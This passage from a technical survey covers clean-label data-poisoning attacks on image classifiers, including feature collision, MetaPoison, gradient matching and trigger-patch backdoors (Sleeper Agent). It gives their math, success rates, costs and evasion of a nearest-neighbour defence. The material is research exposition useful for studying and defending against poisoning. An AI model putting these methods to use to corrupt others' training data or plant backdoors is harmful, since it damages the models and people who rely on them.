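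$$\big|w^\top f(p) - w^\top f(t)\big| \le \|w\| \, \|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

Because the poison still looks like the base image, it enters the training set with the base image's label, and training moves the decision boundary until the classifier gives the poison that label. If the features of the poison and the target are close enough, the target ends up on the same side of the boundary as the poison.

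Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang had used, with the same frozen network. They added one poison to 1,800 training images, retrained the last layer, and repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target. Every attack succeeded, compared with 57% of Koh and Liang's attacks that altered a single image, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The task favoured the attack, as they acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poison.

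A single poison stopped working when the victim trained the earlier layers too. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network with one poisoned frog image, whose features matched those of a target airplane. Training changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of the airplanes. The last layer's boundary hardly moved. The poison depended on a flaw in the features, which the network corrected by training on the poison with its correct label.

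To prevent this, they blended the target into every base image at 30% opacity and used 50 poisons made from different base images. About 60% of attacks then succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. The attack failed without the blending, the variety of base images, or the feature collision.

Shafahi and colleagues call this test "end-to-end training", but the victim's network started from weights already trained on clean data, and the attacker knew those weights. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no $f$ to work with. The attacker can train their own network, but images that collide in its feature space may be far apart in the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) partly solved this with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons in the feature spaces of several networks at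 once. It still assumes that the victim starts from a pretrained feature extractor.

### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, goes back to the bilevel problem and approximates the derivative of training. Their victims train on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 125 images. That makes 80,000 steps, far too many to unroll in memory. MetaPoison instead takes a partly trained surrogate model with weights $\theta_0$ and unrolls the next two steps:

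$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p, Y; \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p, Y; \theta_1)$$

It then evaluates the adversarial loss at $\theta_2$ and backpropagates through both steps to the poisons' pixels. Applying the recursion for unrolled derivatives twice gives the metagradient

$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = -\alpha \Big[ M_1^\top g \; + \; M_0^\top (I - \alpha H_1) \, g \Big]$$

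where $g$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights at $\theta_2$, $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the mixed derivatives $\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}/\partial\theta\,\partial X_p$ at the two steps, and $H_1$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_1$. The term with $M_1$ is the push that the poisons give the weights in the second step. The term with $M_0$ is the push from the first step, after the second step has partly corrected or amplified it.

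The attacker moves the pixels slightly down this gradient, projects them back within the perturbation bounds, and repeats. Huang and colleagues do this 60 times. They took their adversarial loss from earlier work on adversarial examples. It is negative exactly when the model gives the target the attacker's label.

Random batches complicate the procedure, since one batch may contain two poisons and the next none. MetaPoison therefore updates the pixels of all the poisons together at the end of an epoch. During the epoch, whenever a batch contains a poison, the program unrolls training from that point and stores the gradient for that poison.

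### Surrogates at every stage of training

The metagradient depends on $\theta_0$, and the attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will have. Two equally accurate networks trained from different random starts can respond differently to a faint pattern of pixels because they have learned different features. Poisons optimised against one network can depend on details that the victim's network won't have.

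In their published reply to MetaPoison's NeurIPS reviewers, Huang and colleagues reproduced the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which uses a single model. When the victim started from the attacker's initial weights and 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack raised the error 6% above what label flipping achieved. On victims with other initial weights, it did no more damage than label flipping.

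Huang and colleagues also found that if they trained one network and its poisons together, the poisons adapted to the weights of the last few epochs and could no longer steer a network that had just started training. A victim's network passes through every stage of training, so the poisons have to work throughout.

MetaPoison handles both problems with 24 surrogates, staggered one epoch apart. Every update to the poisons uses the average of the 24 metagradients. Each surrogate then trains for one more epoch, and any that has finished its schedule restarts from new random weights. Roughly one surrogate restarts at every update, so the updates keep including networks that the poisons haven't influenced before. In an earlier draft of the paper, Huang and colleagues mention that it worked better to train the surrogates on clean images and insert the poisons only for the look-ahead steps.

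It is less clear how much each precaution contributes. According to the reply to the reviewers, neither re-initialisation without an ensemble nor an ensemble with fixed initial weights is enough for a successful attack. But the appendix of the final paper reports a success rate of 60% with re-initialisation and 51% without it. Adding surrogates helped until there were about 24, but made little difference after that.

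A reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked whether MetaPoison's advantage came from the bilevel formulation or just from using many models. Comparing it with the convex polytope attack partly tests this, since that attack also uses several networks but relies on features rather than unrolling. In a transfer-learning test with the convex polytope attack's set-up, Huang and colleagues report 60% success for MetaPoison and 52% for the convex polytope attack. This gap is much smaller than the one between MetaPoison and plain feature collision, which suggests that using several networks accounts for a good part of the improvement. But this is a single comparison on pretrained networks, and the convex polytope attack can't be run against a victim who trains from scratch.

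### Is two steps enough?

The reviewers also doubted the two-step unroll. One saw no reason to think the algorithm approximated the bilevel problem well, and pointed to older methods with proofs of convergence. In their NeurIPS reply, Huang and colleagues defended the short unroll on grounds of truncation error, numerical error and generalisation, besides the obvious saving in computation.

They cite a theorem by Shaban and colleagues that the truncation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and infer that a few steps are already accurate. That inference is weak because the theorem assumes the loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of deep networks.

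They argue that long unrolls become numerically unstable, as Maclaurin and colleagues had found. That is a good reason not to unroll 80,000 steps, but not a reason to choose two steps over ten.

The argument from generalisation fits the problem better. An exact solution would be exact only for the attacker's surrogates, and the victim's initial weights, data order and perhaps architecture will differ. Huang and colleagues cite a result from hyperparameter tuning, in which solving the inner problem exactly led to overfitting, and propose that a short unroll acts as a regulariser. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) later reported a similar effect when learning a weight for each of 2,000 training examples. Test loss rose when the inner training ran for eight steps, which the paper attributes to overfitting. This support is indirect, because the experiment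 reweighted examples rather than poisoning them.

In a more direct test in the appendix, a single unrolled step produced clearly inferior poisons. Two to nine steps gave about the same success rate, and twelve did slightly better. (One reviewer thought longer unrolls made the attack worse, which was corrected in the reply.) Returns therefore diminish after two steps, but there is no sign, at least up to twelve steps, of the overfitting that the generalisation argument predicts. The experiment can't show how close the two-step gradient is to the gradient of a full run, because every unroll was far shorter than a full run.

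The reviewer's worry about the bilevel problem applies beyond MetaPoison. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that when the inner training problem is nonconvex, neither unrolling nor implicit differentiation necessarily solves the global bilevel problem. Evidence that an attack works on a deep network therefore has to come from experiments, and the reviewer took a similar view after reading the reply. The heuristic seemed to produce poisons that generalised better than a full solution would, but the paper had not explained why.

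One attack by Huang and colleagues gives some idea of how poisons tuned for two training steps can still work after 80,000. They poisoned frog images to make a network misclassify one airplane, with a 10% poison budget. Over the first 25 updates to the poisons, the surrogates' average adversarial loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4. It then levelled off and never went below zero, so the typical surrogate still recognised the airplane. Yet the loss on fully trained victims kept falling, and the poisons continued to improve for as many as 200 updates.

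The explanation in the earlier draft is that small changes to the weights accumulate. A victim who trains for 200 epochs trains on each poison 200 times, and each time the weights move slightly towards misclassifying the target. The quantity MetaPoison minimises is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will work, and an attacker has to train complete models on the poisons to find out.

### Fine-tuning

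To compare MetaPoison with feature collision, Huang and colleagues copied the fine-tuning test of Shafahi and colleagues as closely as they could. The victim starts from pretrained weights that the attacker knows and fine-tunes on all of CIFAR-10. The poisons again contained a copy of the target at 30% opacity, and the researchers turned off MetaPoison's colour shift because the older attack had none. MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among the 50,000 training images (0.05%). Feature collision had needed 50 poisons to reach about 60%.

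The poisons also seemed to work differently. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features for a successful attack with five poisons, the poisons lay apart from both the target and the other images of its class, yet the target had still crossed the decision boundary after fine-tuning.

This matters for defences that look for collisions. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares a training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and flags it if their labels differ from its own. In their reply to the reviewers, Huang and colleagues report that this defence caught none of MetaPoison's poisons, though it had caught every convex polytope poison in its original evaluation. They ran the test themselves and the defence was designed for another attack, so the result shows only that the defence doesn't carry over to MetaPoison.

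### Training from scratch

Huang and colleagues describe MetaPoison as the first clean-label attack to work on networks trained from scratch. Their main experiments used two pairs of classes, poisoned dogs with a target bird and poisoned frogs with a target airplane. For each pair, they took the first ten images of the target class in the CIFAR-10 test set and computed a separate set of poisons for each image. They trained six victim networks on each set with different random seeds, which gave 60 trials per pair. A trial counted as a success only if the victim gave the target the attacker's label, and misclassification into any other class counted as a failure.

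With a 1% budget, about 40% to 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The success rate dropped most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, and was around 20% with 20 poisons (0.04%). A single altered dog image occasionally worked against ResNet-20, one of the three architectures. Accuracy on other images hardly changed, apart from a small drop at a 10% budget.

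These budgets are percentages of the whole dataset, but all the poisons came from one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs, so a 1% budget means altering a tenth of them and a 10% budget all of them. One reviewer asked why it should take so many poisons to mislead a model about one image, and the only answer in the reply was that success rates were lower at smaller budgets.

The averages also hide large differences between targets. Huang and colleagues attacked 20 different airplanes with poisoned frogs and found that success depended more on the particular airplane than on the choice of classes. An attacker who can choose among several targets will therefore do better than the averages, while one who needs a specific image may do much worse.

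Repeated runs of the attack were more consistent. Six sets of 500 poisons, computed with different random seeds for the same bird, had almost identical effects across 300 victims each. Huang and colleagues were surprised that a random 500 poisons from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 computed as a set. They used such subsets in their main experiments, so even the poisons for small budgets came from an optimisation over a whole class of images. The poisons don't depend on one another, which helps the attacker because a victim who scrapes the web may collect only some of them.

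Plots of the features showed the target moving away from its own class and towards the poisons' class during training. In the early layers of the trained network, the poisons sat among images of the target's class, and they joined their own class only in the last layer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the poisons take on features of the target, so that the network can't separate the two. This seems closer to feature collision than what the fine-tuning plots showed. All of these plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and show individual successful attacks, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for supporting them.

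### Unfamiliar settings and a commercial service

The earlier victims used the same architecture and training settings as the surrogates. Huang and colleagues then varied the victim's settings while keeping the poisons fixed, testing eight target birds with 24 victims each. The attack still worked after every change, even random cropping and flipping of the training images, which might have destroyed such faint perturbations. Cropping and flipping lowered the success rate somewhat, as did large changes to the learning rate or batch size.

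Poisons also transferred between architectures, though not equally in both directions. Those computed on a six-layer convolutional network succeeded 87% of the time against VGG13, a deeper network. Poisons made on ResNet-20 worked much better on VGG13 than VGG13's did on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal values during training and may have a regularising effect on the poisons.

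The most realistic test, in 2020, was on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a service that trained an image classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded and revealed neither the architecture nor the training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images poisoned using ResNet-20 surrogate models, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, or 250 dog images, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time.

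A reviewer pointed out that a victim could defeat an attack with such a low success rate by training several models and taking a vote. That would work if each model had an independent 15% chance of being fooled. But Huang and colleagues replied that, for two of the birds, the attack succeeded in all four runs on Google's service, each with a different architecture. If success is concentrated in certain targets, voting does little to protect those targets, though it still protects the others.

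Google's system was only partly a black box. The attackers didn't know how it trained, but they had supplied the entire training set and had access to the other images when they computed their poisons. An attacker who leaves files on the web for a stranger to collect would know much less. The experiment also tested one service as it was in 2020, so it provides little evidence about later ones.

### What the poisons cost to compute

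For each poison, MetaPoison runs a surrogate forwards and backwards 5,760 times:

$$2 \text{ unrolled steps} \times 2 \text{ for backpropagating through them} \times 60 \text{ updates} \times 24 \text{ surrogates} = 5{,}760$$

Huang and colleagues compare this with 12,000 passes for feature collision. Their figure leaves out the training of the surrogates. Training 24 surrogates for one epoch per update over 60 updates takes 1,440 epochs, about seven times as many as training one victim. They argue that an attacker can save the surrogates at various stages of training and reuse them for other targets, and they report that using saved surrogates made the poisons no less effective.

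Making 500 poisons took about six hours on a single graphics processor and making 5,000 took about eight, so most of the time doesn't depend on the number of poisons. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Huang and colleagues expected the computation to grow at least in proportion to the size of the dataset. Because adversarial examples take so much less computation, the researchers thought poisoning was unlikely to become the main threat unless an attacker had no other option. Later in 2020, gradient matching outperformed MetaPoison without unrolling any steps.

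### Other goals, and the reviewers' objections

An attacker using feature collision can only pull the target into the poisons' own class. MetaPoison works from whatever adversarial loss the attacker writes down, which allows other goals. Huang and colleagues tried two in the paper and several more at the reviewers' request:

| Goal | Poison budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a target out of its own class by poisoning that class | 10% | 95–100% success, counting any wrong label |
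| Give a target a chosen label, with poisons from all ten classes | 10% | about 50% success |
| Mislabel more than ten altered versions of one target image | 1% | 52% success |
| Mislabel five different targets | 1% | 34% success |
| Raise the error on one class | 5% | error up 15% |
| Raise the error in general | 5% | error up 8% |

The attack gets weaker as its goal gets broader. Huang and colleagues considered this a minor limitation, because a victim can detect a general loss of accuracy by testing the model on held-out data, whereas a targeted attack leaves no such sign. The reviewer who had asked for the availability tests disagreed, arguing that misclassifying one image will often do little harm and that real attackers had already disrupted a whole system by poisoning in 2016, when they corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

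Another reviewer questioned the threat model, because the attacker needs the entire training set, which seemed unrealistic, and the attack works only for one fixed image known in advance. Someone trying to evade a face recognition system, for instance, would have to fool it with a live picture that doesn't exist yet. The test with altered versions of one image partly answers this objection, but cropped or similarly altered copies of a known photograph vary much less than new photographs of a face.

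The paper by Huang and colleagues received borderline scores, and the conference sought extra reviews before accepting it, according to the meta-review. Several reviewers saw little new in the method, since unrolling, ensembles and the adversarial loss all came from earlier work, but they gave it credit for working in practice. The same year, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions and found that their success was highly sensitive to the test set-up and might not carry over to realistic settings.

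## 2020 to 2021: matching gradients instead of unrolling

MetaPoison is expensive because it unrolls two training steps for each of 24 surrogates. A much cheaper attack follows from unrolling a single step and keeping only the linear part of its effect. Suppose the victim's weights are $\theta$ and the next update moves them by $-\alpha g$, where $g$ is the training gradient. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is small,

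$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \,\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \, g \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean the inner product: multiply the two lists of slopes entry by entry and add up the results. The training gradient is a sum over examples, and the attacker can change only the poisons' share of it, so from here on $g$ stands for that share. To make the adversarial loss fall, the attacker alters the poisons until $g$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the adversarial loss. The victim then lowers the adversarial loss as a side effect of ordinary training.

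For a model with two weights, let the target's gradient (the gradient of the adversarial loss) be $(3, 4)$ and the poisons' gradient be $(4, 3)$. Their inner product is 24, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the predicted fall in the adversarial loss is 2.4. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is $24/25 = 0.96$. A poison gradient of the same length in the direction of $(3, 4)$ would lower the loss by 2.5, and one at right angles to it, such as $(4, -3)$, would have no effect.

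Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this into an attack called gradient matching. With $x_i$ a clean image, $y_i$ its label and $\Delta_i$ the change to its pixels, they minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \; g(\Delta) \big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\| \; \|g(\Delta)\|}, \qquad g(\Delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

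over the $P$ poisons, which is one minus the cosine. They motivate it with an attack that the clean-label rule forbids. If the attacker could put the target image itself into the training set with the wrong label, it would contribute exactly the desired gradient at every stage of training. Gradient matching makes correctly labelled images imitate that contribution.

The objective ignores the length of the gradients because length varies too much during training for the poisons to match it throughout. In a test on CIFAR-10, matching length as well as direction lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%, though matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

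The attacker still needs the derivative of $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the pixels. Write $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{g}$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, $c$ for their cosine, and $M$ for the mixed derivative $\partial g/\partial \Delta$. Then

$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{B} = -\frac{1}{\|g\|} \, M^\top (\hat{u} - c\,\hat{g})$$

In the example, $\hat{u} - c\,\hat{g}$ is $(-0.168, 0.224)$, which turns $(4, 3)$ towards $(3, 4)$ without lengthening it. When the cosine is near zero, the formula reduces to $-M^\top \hat{u}$ divided by a length, and this is almost the metagradient from unrolling one step. The main difference is that unrolling evaluates the target's gradient after the step instead of before it.

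That makes the attack's success a little surprising, since one-step unrolling had produced clearly worse poisons in the MetaPoison experiments. More thorough optimisation may partly explain it. Geiping and colleagues update the pixels 250 times, compared with 60 in MetaPoison, and when they stopped after 50 updates the success rate fell to 40%.

### One surrogate, with restarts and augmentation

Gradient matching needs only one surrogate, already trained on clean data, and its weights stay fixed while the attacker optimises the poisons. The target's gradient is therefore constant, and each update uses only the poisons, not the rest of the training set. Geiping and colleagues use the saved computation to run the optimisation from eight random starting perturbations and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

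At first, poisons made this way succeeded every time against victims who trained on the unchanged images, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who used data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops and flips each image during training. Geiping and colleagues then applied the same kind of random transformations to the poisons during optimisation and differentiated through the transformations. This raised the success rate against victims who used augmentation to 91.25%.

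They conclude that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates, which reached 78.75%. However, their table lists the ensemble's victims as training without augmentation, a setting where a single surrogate reached 100%. Either the table has a misprint or the ensemble made the attack worse, so this comparison is weak evidence.

### Does the alignment last?

The derivation covers one training step at one set of weights, and the victim takes thousands of steps from a different random start. Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about what happens if the alignment persists. It assumes that the adversarial loss has a lower limit and that its gradient changes no faster than some constant $\lambda$ times the distance the weights move. Let $G$ be the full training gradient, clean images included. A standard inequality then limits the error of the linear approximation:

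$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha G) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}, G \rangle + \frac{\lambda \alpha^2}{2} \|G\|^2$$

If $G$ were $(4, 3)$ in the earlier example, the last term would be $0.125\lambda$, so the loss would certainly fall if $\lambda$ were below 19.2. The proposition's general condition on the learning rate is

$$\alpha \lambda < \beta \cos\gamma \; \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|G\|}$$

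for some fixed $\beta < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. (The published statement prints the ratio upside down, but the proof has it the right way up.) Each step that meets the condition lowers the adversarial loss. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero. The victim has then reached a stationary point of the attacker's objective, though not necessarily one where the loss is low enough to change the prediction.

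The proposition's strongest assumption is persistent alignment, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. It requires the whole training gradient, most of which comes from clean images, to be aligned at nearly all the weights the victim passes through. The attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at the surrogate's weights.

To see whether alignment persists in practice, they trained one ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) on poisoned data and another on clean data. They measured the cosine between the target's gradient and each batch's gradient, and averaged it over each epoch. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network, whereas it later turned negative for the clean one, meaning that ordinary training was then pushing the target away from the attacker's label.

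These curves support the assumption on average, but the proposition requires something stronger. With a 1% poison budget and batches of 128 images, about 28% of batches contain no poison, and those steps may well raise the adversarial loss. The proposition also describes gradient descent on the full training set rather than on random batches. It is therefore better read as an explanation of how the attack can work than as a guarantee.

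The curves also come from fairly short training runs of 40 epochs. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained their victim models for 160 epochs and got a success rate of 72.9% from gradient matching, where Geiping and colleagues had reported about 90%. They attribute the difference to the longer training, and their own comparison of the two training lengths also shows a decline, even though longer training gives the poisons more chances to act.

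### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target image and poison class, computed one set of poisons for each, and trained eight new victims on every set. As with MetaPoison, an attack counted as successful only if the victim gave the target the attacker's label. The poison budget was 1%. They compared gradient matching with feature collision, with MetaPoison, and with Bullseye Polytope, a 2020 attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space:

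| Victim | Perturbation bound (of 255) | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 90% | 42.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Six-layer network | 32 | 86.25% | 35% (bound of 16) | 78.75% | 52.5% |

To test the two feature-space attacks, the researchers used each attack's objective with their own surrogate, restarts and augmentation, so the large gap on ResNet-18 is due to the objective. Matching last-layer features works against a shallow network trained from scratch but hardly at all against a deeper one, whereas gradient matching takes every layer's weights into account.

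The comparison with MetaPoison is harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison's original code, which had been tuned for a bound of 8 and a colour shift that this test didn't allow. On the six-layer network it did worse with a bound of 32 than with 16, so they reported the result for 16. Everyone who wrote the MetaPoison paper was also on this team, so unfamiliarity with the older attack is unlikely to explain its lower scores. Under the tighter bound of 8, He and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 35.4% for gradient matching and 28.1% for MetaPoison.

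Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Attacking several targets at once was much harder. With the budget still at 1%, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. For four targets, raising the budget to 4% increased the rate to 65%, but a 6% budget gave only 46%. With sixteen targets and a 4% budget, the rate was 18%.

### A common benchmark

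All these success rates depend on the test set-up. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four older attacks and changed one condition at a time. In close copies of the original tests, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When the victims trained with stochastic gradient descent and data augmentation, both standard practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut feature collision's success to 7%. Some of the "clean-label" poisons were also visibly distorted, including a cat that had become unrecognisable.

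The usual practice of stating the poison budget as a percentage of the training set also proved unreliable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while varying the size of the training set, and success rates changed with no consistent trend. Poisoning the same percentage therefore doesn't make two attacks comparable if they were tested on datasets of different sizes.

Their benchmark fixes these conditions. In its main test of training from scratch, the attacker may alter 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%), changing each pixel value by at most 8, and uses a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The victims are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 (a compact network) and a VGG11 (an older design), each trained for 200 epochs. Every attack is tested on the same 100 trials, with randomly drawn targets and base images.

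The older attacks almost completely failed this test, with average success rates between 0.67% and 2.67%. Gradient matching averaged 26% when Schwarzschild and colleagues ran it. Geiping and colleagues reported a similar average for their own run, along with the results for each victim:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
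| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

Even with the surrogate's own architecture, the success rate was 45%, half the 90% from the earlier test. The tighter perturbation bound probably explains much of the difference. When He and colleagues lowered the bound from 16 to 8 and kept the other conditions the same, gradient matching's success rate fell from 72.9% to 35.4%. At a bound of 4, it was 10.3%.

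The 8% success rate on VGG11 shows how much the attack can depend on the architecture. Adding more ResNet-18 surrogates didn't help, so the random initialization of a single surrogate wasn't the only problem. A mixed ensemble that included VGG11 surrogates raised success on VGG11 to 35% and barely changed the other two results. This shows that one set of poisons can work on several known architectures, but not that it will work on an unknown one.

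Gradient matching did not have the highest success rate in every test. In the benchmark's test on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images with more classes, the attacker alters 250 images and uses a VGG16 as the surrogate, and the victims are also VGG16s. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, though with only 25 trials the difference could easily be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the attacks have no simple ranking.

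The benchmark and the attack are both still in use. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) treats gradient matching as representative of the state of the art. *SAGE* (2026), another defence paper, follows the benchmark's protocol but runs 20 trials instead of 100 and also allows bounds of 16 and 22, so its results aren't directly comparable with the originals.

### ImageNet, and what the attack costs

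No earlier poisoning attack had worked on networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues could download an ImageNet model to make their poisons instead of training one. By poisoning 0.05% of the training images, or somewhat over 500, with a perturbation bound of 8, they made a newly trained ResNet-18 assign the attacker's label to the target 80% of the time.

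This 80% success rate is higher than the rate on CIFAR-10 with the same bound, even though a much smaller share of the data was poisoned. One likely reason is that an ImageNet picture at this size has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so small changes can add up to a larger effect. The 80% is a rough estimate, however, because the ImageNet tests generally used ten targets with one victim each. Eight successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%.

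Computing the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days for the same job, at least 3,000 times as long. Nobody ran that attack, and the estimate comes from counting the equivalent epochs of training:

$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

This count adds a third step, training the surrogate, to the earlier count for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues then add the epochs needed to train the surrogates to their staggered starting points, $0 + 1 + \dots + 23$. They give this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the correct figures are 276 and 8,916. The error makes no practical difference. Saving and reusing surrogates would matter more, and they acknowledge that it would reduce the computation MetaPoison needs.

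Gradient matching takes little computation, mainly because it processes only the poisons. If the poisons make up 0.1% of the training set, running 250 updates from each of eight starting points processes as many images as two epochs of ordinary training, although each image takes more computation.

Gradient matching also requires less knowledge of the victim's data. It needs only the images to be poisoned and a trained model, whereas MetaPoison needs the entire training set. Geiping and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by training the surrogate and the victim on different random parts of the data, which also removed some of the poisons from the victim's part. The attack succeeded in four of five runs when each part was half of the data, and in three of five when each was 30%.

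The attack was harder to carry out on a training system whose details the researchers didn't know. They uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, the service that MetaPoison had attacked using CIFAR-10, and trained five models for a single target. All five models ranked the attacker's label among their top five predictions, but only one ranked it first. The perturbation bound was 32, four times as large as in the main ImageNet result.

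### Backdoors from the same objective

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to make a backdoor, so that the model would give any image of a chosen source class the attacker's label if the image carried a small coloured patch. The adversarial loss is the average loss over many patched images from the source class. The poisons are slightly altered images of the class the attacker wants the model to predict, and the patch never appears in the training data.

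Plain gradient matching caused 34% of patched test images to get the attacker's label, for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a bound of 16. (These percentages count test images, so they aren't comparable with the success rates for single targets.) Souri and colleagues then made two changes:

| Method | Patched images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 34% |
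| With retraining of the surrogate | 59% |
| With selection of the images to poison | 63% |
| With both | 85% |

The original attack tunes poisons on a surrogate model trained only on clean data, but the victim will train on the poisons too. To address this mismatch, Souri and colleagues pause the optimisation four times, retrain the surrogate on the poisoned dataset, and continue with the new weights. Retraining adds back some of the computation that gradient matching had saved.

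They choose to poison the images whose training gradients are longest. Under the linear approximation at the start of this section, the predicted fall in the adversarial loss is the learning rate times the cosine between the two gradients times both their lengths. The matching objective improves only the cosine, so starting with images that already have long gradients should help by making one of those lengths larger.

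Transfer was again poor with a single surrogate. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked on 29% of patched images for a MobileNetV2 victim and 32% for a VGG11. Souri and colleagues also tried ensembles that left out the victim's architecture, a fairer test of transfer than the mixed ensemble in the benchmark. These averaged 54% across three victims, and including the victim's architecture raised the average to 73%. The ensembles reached these rates without any retraining, so using several different surrogates seems to matter more for transfer than retraining one.

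On ImageNet, with at most 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 44% of patched images, and on 22% without retraining. The success rate varied between pairs of classes, from almost every patched image to very few.

### Aiming at a worse model than the surrogate

He and colleagues tried to make the poisons less dependent on one surrogate without training more of them. The victim's weights will differ from the surrogate's, perhaps in a way that weakens the attack. Their method therefore shifts the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest,

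$$\hat{v} = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|}$$

and computes the target's gradient at $\theta + \hat{v}$. The poisons then match this gradient instead of the one at $\theta$. With the target gradient $(3, 4)$ and the distance $\rho = 0.05$ that they use, the weights move by $(0.03, 0.04)$. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low nearby, and it adds little computation.

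The gains were larger when the attacker could change the images less. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, the success rate rose from 72.9% to 80.1% under a bound of 16, and from 35.4% to 48.4% under a bound of 8. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 62.1% to 86.8% under a bound of 8.

The method was less effective when the architecture changed. For poisons made on a ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, the success rate rose from 68.5% to 75.2% on MobileNetV2 and from 42.9% to 47.6% on VGG11. Those gains are no larger than the gain on ResNet-18, so the gap between architectures remained. This is expected, because the method searches for a worse model only among small changes to the surrogate's weights, and such changes can't turn a ResNet-18 into a VGG11.

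## 2019 to 2022: how poisoning compares with attacks on test inputs

Much of the procedure in gradient matching comes from adversarial examples, including the projected gradient steps and the perturbation bound. But the gradients are different, and a linear model is enough to show how.

Let the model score an input as $w^\top x$, and let the loss for the input's label be $\ell(w^\top x)$. The gradient for an adversarial example is

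$$\nabla_x L = \ell'(w^\top x)\, w$$

A poison has to work through a weight update. Write $v$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights. As in gradient matching, the attacker wants a large inner product between $v$ and the poison's training gradient, which is $\ell'(w^\top x)\,x$. To increase it, the attacker moves the poison along

$$\nabla_x \langle \nabla_w L, v \rangle = \ell'(w^\top x)\, v + \ell''(w^\top x)\,(x^\top v)\, w$$

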